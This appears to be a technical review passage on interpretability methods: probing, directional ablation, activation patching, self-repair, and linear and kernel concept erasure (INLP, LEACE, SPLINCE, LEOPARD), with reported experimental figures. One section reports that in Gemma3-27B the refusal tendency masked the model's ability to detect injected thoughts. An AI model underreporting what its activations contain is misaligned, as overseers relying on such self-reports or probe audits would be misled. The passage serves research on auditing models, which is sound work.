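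The layer where a concept is most readable wasn't the layer where deleting the probe's direction did most harm on the bracket task.

| Model, on bracket depth | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba, 130 million | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, damage peaked at an earlier layer than readability did. A researcher who picks a layer by its probe score and tests only that layer could therefore easily conclude that Mamba doesn't use bracket depth. The size of the losses is uncertain, since the standard deviation for the larger Pythia was 23 points.

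The loss from deleting a single direction also needs to be compared with the loss from deleting a random direction at the same layer. On the parity task, deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one at 22 of Mamba's 24 layers and 10 of the smaller Pythia's 12.

Jiang took pairs of strings with different answers, ran Mamba on one, and inserted the layer-22 activation from the other at the position where the model gives its answer. On parity, this restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's score for the other string's answer. The whole activation at that position is therefore nearly sufficient to determine the answer, even though deleting the probe's direction one layer later had almost no effect.

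### Behaviour that depends on one direction and the remainder

In some larger models, a single direction accounts for much but not all of a behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model can report that someone has tampered with its activations. The experimenters added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to an activation in Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They did this for 500 concepts and split them into 242 that the model detected relatively often and 258 that it detected rarely.

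The mean difference between the two groups gives a direction u. Each concept vector v then splits into two parts:

v = (v·u)u + remainder.

The experimenters swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group.

| Concepts | Detection, no swap | Component along u swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected often | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Detected rarely | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

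The groups start 57.3 points apart. Swapping the component along u lowers the higher group by 47% of that gap and raises the lower group by 44% of it. Swapping the remainder moves them by 38% and 42% of the gap, respectively. The two parts have about equal effects, so testing only one would have missed roughly half of the total.

A hybrid of two concepts is an unusual vector, which could by itself explain some of the fall from 66.1%. The rise from 8.8% is harder to explain this way, because damaging a vector wouldn't normally make the model detect it more often. Swapping remainders between two concepts in the same group would show how much the mixing itself matters.

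*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also looked for directions other than u. The experimenters projected u out of the vectors of the often-detected concepts and took three principal components of what remained. Adding any of the three to the model's activations triggered detection, and so did adding its opposite. A single linear score can't explain this, because reversing a vector flips the sign of its score. In 23.3% of tested pairs of often-detected concepts, the model also detected both the difference between the two vectors and its reverse.

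A direction that points well away from u also affected detection. In a test with weaker injections, deleting the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The refusal direction has a cosine of only −0.09 with the first principal component of the concept vectors, which nearly coincides with u (cosine 0.97). The model's tendency to refuse had therefore partly hidden its ability to detect injections, and a low detection rate did not reliably show what the activations contained.

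The derailing experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* has a similar pattern. Derailing means asking a clarifying question instead of answering, and Llama-3.3-70B did this on 42 of 100 prompts that mildly conflicted with its values. Adding the mean-difference direction at layer 40 raised the rate on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. These were large edits, using vectors about as long as a typical activation at that layer. Deleting the direction, as described earlier, cut derailing by more than half but did not end it.

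Error in the estimated direction may be enough to explain the remaining cases, though they could also come from other directions. The estimates from the two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. If their errors were independent and similar in size, each estimate had a cosine of about √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with the true mean difference, and deleting either one would leave √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 42% of the length of the true gap. A new probe on the ablated activations, trained and tested on separate prompts, could show how much of the gap remained. The original probe also reflected more than the model's own tendency to derail. A probe on a much smaller model that never produced these responses predicted them with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. The ambiguity of the prompts probably explains much of the smaller model's accuracy.

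### A subspace that restores most of a behaviour

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, report a case in which the remainder seems to do nothing. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. In a corrupted version of the prompt, they broke the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers.

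They then looked for directions at layer 30 that vary together with the correct answer. They kept enough directions to cover 98% of this shared variation, which took 68–73 out of 4,096. If P projects onto those directions, their edit to the corrupted run was

h' = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted).

This is called activation patching because it copies part of one run's activation into another. To patch the complement instead, they replaced P with I − P.

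| Part copied from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Its 4,023-dimensional complement | 40.0% | 0% |
| Everything | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The clean prompt gave 66.0%. A related test measured how often each subspace could be used to make the model answer according to a different relation. The learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one learned from unrelated relations, so the effect is specific to the directions in the first subspace.

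But the zero for the complement doesn't mean that the model ignores it. Patching the complement on top of the subspace, which is the same as patching everything, raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5%. In another test, Tang and colleagues measured how examples in the prompt changed the activation and added only the complement's part of that change to a run without examples. Accuracy was 39% with the change from one example and 58% with the change from twelve. They accept that the complement is informative, and describe the subspace as the main carrier of the task, not the only one.

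It is also unclear whether the subspace carries the task or the answer. Tang and colleagues chose its directions using the output vectors for the correct answers, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. By then the activation may already encode the answer "Paris" as well as the rule "give the capital". Copying either one would restore accuracy equally well.

A noise test also suggests that the model depends on the subspace. Random noise about twice the length of the activation cut accuracy to a little over 20% when it lay in the subspace, while noise of the same length in the complement left accuracy at about two thirds. But the complement has 55 times as many dimensions, so each of its directions received about 1/55 as much noise variance as each direction in the subspace. The test confirms that the subspace contains sensitive directions, but it is weaker evidence about whether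 the complement does too.

The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, where patching 45 directions restored 83.7% of the gap and patching the complement lowered accuracy. They were weaker on a task where Llama-3-8B had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish. Patching 92 directions restored 40.5% of the gap, patching the complement restored 1.0%, and patching the whole activation restored 72.0%, so about 30 points of the recovery required patching both parts together.

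### Later layers can hide the effect of a deletion

A model may use a component and still behave almost normally after researchers delete it, because later components change their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect* while studying how a language model recalls facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLP layers that lowered the score of the model's most favoured token.

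In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, and found that models from several families compensated for the loss. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step and part to small sets of neurons, and doubted that there was a single mechanism.

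*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example of how much compensation can reduce the effect of an ablation. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name. Removing all three lowered that name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. The paper's method therefore measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the main heads present and then with them removed. A head is probably a backup if ablating it has a much larger effect when the main heads are removed.

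An auditor could make the same comparison for directions by deleting a second direction with the first intact, and again with the first already deleted. If a later layer can use either copy in the (y, y) example, deleting only one has no effect on the behaviour, but deleting both destroys it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu question whether backups switch on in response to damage. They argue that the later components were already opposing the deleted one, and that deleting it merely removes the opposition. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer, a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, and the rest of the model adds 4, for a total of 7. Deleting the first neuron also removes the later neuron's response, so the total becomes 4. The score falls by 3 instead of 5, which looks like repair even though nothing new has switched on.

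To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead of only deleting it. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to different doses λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 has no difference between true and false, and −1 is the opposite signal. If a later component r responds in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line:

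E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A negative slope γ_r means the component opposes the signal. A backup that switches on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. This favours a gradual response over a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might fit too. The team chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. The evidence comes from one kind of question, apart from a check on the name task in GPT-2 Small.

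Thinking in doses also exposes a problem with one-direction ablation. Suppose the component along u is 12 for French sentences and 10 for English ones. The usual formula sets both to zero. This removes the difference, but it also moves both far outside the range of 10 to 12 that later layers normally receive. In the terms used by Ahmad and colleagues, zero is a dose of −11 for French and +11 for English. Any change in behaviour could come from this shift instead of from the lost information. Setting the component to the midpoint m avoids the shift:

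h' = h − (h·u − m)u.

Here both components become 11, so the two languages still become identical along u.

Other evidence also suggests that a model's components normally work partly against each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, all except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. In models with this pattern, a probe may read information from one layer that the next layer largely removes, so finding information at a layer is weak evidence that the model later uses it.

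Opposition may not explain every backup response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, removing them one at a time. Backup heads then contributed more, while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this response, so the backup heads must respond at least partly through other routes.

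### An edit can activate an unused pathway

The opposite error is also possible: an edit can change behaviour even though the model never used the concept at that point. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching. To copy the component along a unit vector v from example A to example B, a researcher computes

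h_B' = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v.

Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. No later layer uses the first coordinate. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the first is unused and the second is the same in both examples.

Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two, adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The patch has used the difference in the first coordinate to change the second from 0 to 1, which activates a normally dormant pathway. The output can therefore change as if the model had read the concept from v.

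One-direction ablation can do the same thing. Deleting v turns A into (0.5, −0.5) and B into (−0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate now differs between A and B, although it contained no information about the concept before the ablation. The model's behaviour may change sharply even though it never used the concept, and a refitted probe can still read the concept perfectly.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, including on the name task. They expect these directions to be common inside multi-layer perceptrons, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They argue that patching the residual stream is less risky, and describe a direction there whose role they confirmed by other means. This is somewhat reassuring for the in-context learning experiments, which patched the residual stream with directions that were not selected for their effect when patched.

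Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way the experiments trained and evaluated their directions. Their objection is about when a direction should be called an illusion, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic above. A researcher can check for the problem by separating v into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and patching only the first part. If the effect disappears, the original patch probably depended on a difference that the model doesn't normally use.

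## What goes wrong when more directions are deleted?

If a concept survives the deletion of one direction, deleting more until no probe can find it also removes whatever else the activation holds along those directions, so the model's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The size of the deletion alone can change behaviour, as Jiang's random deletions did for Pythia on the bracket task.

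The damage can also look like successful debiasing. One common test of bias in word embeddings measures whether male names are closer than female names to words about careers. INLP lowered the bias score to 0.008, while a single mean projection lowered it only to 0.173. Haghighatkhah and colleagues matched INLP's result by adding random deletions to the mean projection. As with the word-similarity scores, INLP's advantage probably came from losing dimensions.

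### When the leftover signal belongs to another concept

In the earlier dataset, 20% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses. An edit could remove every difference between women and men in the same profession but keep the profession itself. If the dataset has as many women as men, guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everyone else would still be right 57.5% of the time. A refitted probe could do the same, because the activations would still encode who is a nurse.

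The signal comes from the gap that remains between the overall averages, which is 0.15v if v is the gap between nurses and non-nurses. If g is the gap between women and men within each profession, the overall gap before the edit was

δ = g + 0.15v.

An auditor who requires probe accuracy to fall to 50% would also have to delete 0.15v, which would remove the information about profession. The auditor can avoid this by running separate probes on nurses and on everyone else. If both probes score at chance, the leftover signal comes from profession.

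Deleting the mean difference δ in one step doesn't avoid the problem, because δ contains part of v. The damage can be large when two concepts are closely associated. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained, but linear classifiers could use less of it.

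The association was weaker in the biographies that *LEACE* used, and erasing gender did less damage. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158, because linear guardedness doesn't cover differences within a profession.

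### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues applied their removal test, amnesic probing, to six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT. They ran INLP on the activations after the last layer, passed the result to BERT's output stage, and checked how often the model still produced the right word.

Besides the random deletions, Elazar and colleagues used a second control for collateral damage, which restores the deleted property. They appended 32 numbers encoding the word's correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the output stage. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the deletion must have removed something else too.

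The table covers the four properties whose deletion did harm. Accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The two sets of part-of-speech tags differ in how finely they divide nouns, verbs and so on.

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After INLP, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
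| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |

The result for coarse tags is fairly convincing. INLP did much more harm than random deletion, and giving the labels back restored accuracy to about the level an unedited model reaches with the same extra labels. The errors also fit the explanation. When the test hid the target word, BERT after the deletion predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it.

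The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Deleting 738 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation leaves only about 30, so the random control alone destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words. Restoring the label information still left accuracy more than 20 points below its original level, and Elazar and colleagues accept that INLP must have removed unrelated features.

Full recovery doesn't prove that the deletion was clean, because the retrained output stage might use the extra labels to make up for the loss of unrelated information.

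### Why a probe can choose the wrong features

INLP may damage other information from its first step, because the probe whose direction it deletes can rely on a correlated concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the target concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. INLP's support vector machines are probes of this kind.

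Suppose an activation has one coordinate for profession, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and one for gender, positive for women and negative for men. The data contain four kinds of people:

- female nurses at (1, 1);
- male surgeons at (−1, −1);
- female surgeons at (−1, 4);
- male nurses at (1, −4).

The gender coordinate alone separates women from men perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the examples closest to the boundary are the female nurses and male surgeons, whose profession matches their gender. Weighting both coordinates equally puts these examples √2 ≈ 1.41 from the boundary, and the other two groups are farther away. The widest-margin probe for gender therefore gives half its weight to profession.

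Deleting that probe's direction turns an activation (m, p) into ((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2). Suppose a classifier ignores gender and calls someone a nurse when the first coordinate is positive. A new female nurse at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1), so the classifier now calls her a surgeon. A male nurse at (1, −4) moves to (2.5, −2.5) and is still classified as a nurse. The edit has made the classifier's decisions depend on gender.

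Kumar and colleagues tested whether this failure occurs in practice by applying INLP to classifiers that didn't use the target concept. In one test, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions. They trained the classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to rely on negation, and removing negation should have had little effect. But whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used to fit INLP, the deletions eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

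Stopping the deletion early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept being removed was sentence length. The two labels matched in 80% of examples. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it had become sensitive to length, and changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would make it look as if these classifiers used the concept when they did not. They are right if the only evidence is a drop in accuracy. Giving the concept labels back could reveal the mistake, but this control is weakest when the concept and the task label are strongly correlated, which is also when it is most needed. If the concept matches the task label 80% of the time, the restored labels alone are enough for 80% accuracy on the task, regardless of what INLP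 destroyed.

Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on INLP, accepts that such cases exist but maintains that the methods work in practice. Ravfogel adds that controls like those in amnesic probing can help measure how robust a result is. The experiments on BERT partly support both sides. The controls worked well for coarse part-of-speech tags, but they couldn't isolate the effect of dependency labels after INLP had removed most of the activation.

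### Repeating the test with smaller deletions

Methods based on class averages need to delete far fewer directions. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, editing one layer at a time. Twenty steps of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

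The two methods also gave different results for where the tags matter. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that the model's use of the tags is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP's result is hard to attribute to the tags because INLP removed so much else.

In the earlier experiment, Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. The remaining effect of coarse tags also peaked at layer 11, at 41 percentage points. The random control in *LEACE* deleted only 18 dimensions, so it could not correct for the size of INLP's deletion. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect that layer's sensitivity to losing almost half its dimensions.

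*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the full procedure with both controls on three of the original properties. The table shows BERT's accuracy at producing the right word, which was 94.1% before any deletion. Each random control deletes as many directions as the method above it.

| Deletion | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
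|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

How important dependency labels appear depends heavily on the method used to remove them. Removing them lowers accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Someone who had run only INLP would have greatly overestimated how much BERT relies on them. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

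For dependency labels and fine tags, random deletion did even more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a link between these properties and BERT's behaviour, but the comparison isn't fair to INLP. For dependency labels, INLP's count was 779 directions, more than the activation's 768 dimensions. That many random directions span the whole space, so the control deleted the entire activation.

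INLP's directions overlap, so deleting them removes fewer dimensions than there are directions. In the version of the test with hidden words, deleting 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the activations (the number of dimensions they span) by only 425. A fair control would delete as many dimensions as INLP removed.

The case for the smaller deletions doesn't depend on this comparison. Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions, did clearly more harm than their random controls, and allowed a nearly full recovery. They also lowered the accuracy of new probes to near or below that of always guessing the most common label. The published figures come from single runs on one model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

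### Erasing a concept at every layer

Deleting a concept at one layer may not keep it out of later ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, new probes at later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Later layers may rebuild a linear signal from nonlinear traces of the tags or from neighbouring words.

*LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. It fits the edits one layer at a time, in order, each to activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

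Fitting all the edits to the unedited model and switching them on together takes less work, but it can fail. Suppose the average activations for nouns and verbs differ by (2, 0) at layer 1, and layer 2 adds a further difference of (0, 2), which it computes from nonlinear traces. In the unedited model, the gap after layer 2 is (2, 2), so the edit for that layer deletes the direction (1, 1). But once the first edit is active, the gap is only (0, 2). Deleting the direction (1, 1) turns this into (−1, 1), which a linear probe can still read. Concept scrubbing would have measured the (0, 2) gap and deleted that direction instead.

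*LEACE* reports that INLP can't be applied at every layer because the damage accumulates until the model produces gibberish. The paper instead compares LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also makes the class averages equal but uses an orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, SAL is the same as deleting the mean-difference direction.

The test removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured how well they predicted ordinary text. Scores are in bits per byte, the average uncertainty about each byte of text, so lower is better. The last row of the table is a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

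| Edit | LLaMA-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* treats the contrast with random deletion as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. However, the measured size of that effect depends on the erasure method. LEACE and SAL both make part-of-speech tags linearly unreadable on the data used to fit them, but SAL raised LLaMA-7B's score by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04. The extra 1.51 bits under SAL are damage that wasn't needed to erase the tags.

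LEACE may do unnecessary damage too. After the LEACE edits, Pythia-6.9B predicted text worse than the frequency baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the edits must also have disrupted how later layers work. The random control can't rule this out, because its directions were not matched for variance. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts that check whether behaviour changes as expected.

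### Protecting the information a task needs

LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes a concept, but even a small edit can damage information that a task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which must make the concept linearly unreadable without changing the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

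For two-valued labels, let δ again be the gap between the class averages for the concept, and let t be the gap for the task. SPLINCE has the same form as LEACE,

x' = x − s(x)δ,

but it also requires the score s(x) to have the same average in both task classes, which leaves t unchanged. This is possible only if t and δ are not parallel.

For example, let δ = (1, 2) and let the task gap be t = (2, 1), and suppose the activations vary equally in all directions. LEACE uses the score (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 and shrinks the task gap to (1.2, −0.6). SPLINCE uses (−x₁ + 2x₂)/3 and leaves the task gap unchanged, but its average squared change to the activations is 2.8 times as large as LEACE's.

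SPLINCE doesn't save any linear information that LEACE destroys. In the example, the activation after either edit depends only on 2x₁ − x₂, and the two methods place this number along different directions. Holsteg and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either edit. The choice matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, because its weights were trained with the task information along its original direction.

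They tested this on Llama models by editing the last layer and measuring how each model chose between "he" and "she" after a sentence about someone's profession. Some professions are male by stereotype, such as "plumber", and others by definition, such as "waiter" as opposed to "waitress". They wanted the edit to remove the effect of stereotype and keep the effect of definition. Each number below is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's score for stereotype or definition rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

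| Model and edit | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most influence for definitions. But SPLINCE still changed that influence, raising it by about half in Llama 2 7B and lowering it by about 30% in Llama 3 8B, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where the directions that later layers use may not covary with the task label.

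SPLINCE also doesn't resolve the conflict between erasing a concept across the whole dataset and erasing it within each group. He et al. propose giving up the first aim and deleting only the differences that remain among examples with the same task label. In the nursing example, this means deleting g and keeping 0.15v.

On the chest X-rays, this raised the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.731 to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, chest tubes were no easier to detect than after ordinary LEACE (AUROC 0.767 versus 0.771). Across the whole dataset, though, tubes were easier to detect, because the edit keeps the diagnosis by design and the diagnosis predicts the tube. The method also needs enough examples of every combination of labels, but only about 100 of the images available for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

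## Can a concept survive when no linear probe finds it?

A concept can survive when no linear probe finds it. Deleting the mean-difference direction makes the class averages equal, which stops linear probes trained with a convex loss from detecting the concept. The two sets of activations can still differ in their spread, their shape, or how their coordinates vary together, and a nonlinear probe can use any of these differences.

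### Equal averages, different distributions

In one example, a concept has two equally common classes and an activation has a single coordinate x. In both classes x follows a normal distribution with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the narrow class and 3 in the wide class. The means are equal, so x linearly guards the concept. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, gives x a weight of zero and predicts a probability of one half for each class, whatever the value of x.

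A person could do better by choosing the cut-off by hand. Values above 1.57 are more common in the wide class, so assigning those values to the wide class and all others to the narrow class is right for 94% of the narrow class and 30% of the wide class, or 62% overall. Values below −1.57 are also more common in the wide class, but a single cut-off on x can't pick out both tails, so a better rule puts the cut-off on the absolute value of x. That rule is right for 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class, or 74% overall, and no other rule does better.

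Logistic regression doesn't find the 62% rule, even though the rule uses a linear score, x − 1.57. The logistic loss grows with the distance between a misclassified point and the cut-off, and the wide class has many points far on the wrong side, so the score has an average loss of about 1.29, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however far the point is from the cut-off, which makes it a non-convex measure. Linear guardedness only limits what a linear score can achieve under convex losses, so it doesn't cap the score's accuracy.

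He and colleagues point out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. In the earlier example, where one French sentence in ten was an extreme outlier, a French sentence outscores an English one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

Small differences in variance between classes can add up across coordinates. Suppose an activation has 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and a variance of 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other. The best rule for a single coordinate is right about 51% of the time, while a cut-off on the activation's squared length is right about 82% of the time. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but a difference too small to notice in any one direction can still be easy to detect from the whole activation.

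### What remains may not be a copy

Nonlinear concepts also make it harder to tell whether a deletion has lost anything. Suppose x and y are independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and the concept is x² + y². The best guess from x alone is x² + 1, which accounts for half of the concept's variance. After x is deleted, the best guess from y is y² + 1, which also accounts for half.

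When the feature is x² + y², a researcher who fits a probe to x, deletes x and fits a new probe to y will see no drop in performance and might conclude that y holds a second copy of the feature. But x and y together determined the feature exactly, and y alone leaves half of its variance unpredictable. In Jiang's example, the activation held two identical copies, so deleting one lost nothing. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to compare the best probe on the whole activation before the deletion with the best probe on what remains. Both probes must be nonlinear, because neither x nor y is correlated with the feature.

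### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

Trained models do contain traces of a concept that linear probes miss. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a small neural network predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. INLP's extra deletions therefore gave no more protection against a nonlinear probe.

The gap between linear probes and neural networks was larger on the face photographs that He and colleagues used. After LEACE, linear probes had average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs across the four vision models, while neural networks had averages between 0.863 and 0.903, so a linear audit would have detected little remaining information about the concept.

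### Erasing with a kernel

A linear probe could solve the narrow-and-wide example if it received x² as an extra input, because the average of x² is 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide class. This suggests that nonlinear traces could be erased by expanding each activation into a longer list of features, such as squares and products of coordinates, and deleting a direction from that list.

A kernel makes this practical. It is a function of two activations that equals the dot product of their expanded lists, so an algorithm that uses only dot products can run without computing the lists. For activations with two coordinates, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. The Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by distance, corresponds to infinitely many features.

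Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues applied RLACE, which trains a classifier and a deletion against each other, to these expanded features in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022). To get back to ordinary word embeddings, they trained a network to produce vectors whose expanded features match the edited ones as closely as possible.

Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and the same settings averaged 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. The protection did not transfer. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier that used a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel had been used for the erasure. (These edited vectors only approximate the intended deletion, so the 97% isn't directly comparable with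 the 81.6% after mean projection.)

Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find a single kernel whose features contained all the information about gender, but concluded that their results contradicted this hope. Each kernel uses different features, so one can miss a difference that another detects. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one class and has a standard normal distribution in the other. Both classes have a mean of 0 and an average square of 1, so a degree-2 kernel detects no difference. But the average fourth power is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second, and a rule that checks whether x is exactly +1 or −1 always identifies the class correctly.

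They also tested for stereotyped associations between names and academic fields. The bias score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 whichever kernel they used, including the linear one. An improvement on this kind of test therefore gives little evidence about whether nonlinear traces remain.

### Matching whole distributions

A more direct approach is to make the two classes' distributions the same in every respect. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD. It measures the difference between two classes by the maximum mean discrepancy,

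MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E is an average, k is a kernel, a and a′ are two random activations from one class, and b and b′ are two from the other. The formula compares similarity within the classes to similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the narrow-and-wide example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives 0.577 + 0.229 − 0.603 ≈ 0.20, although the means are equal.

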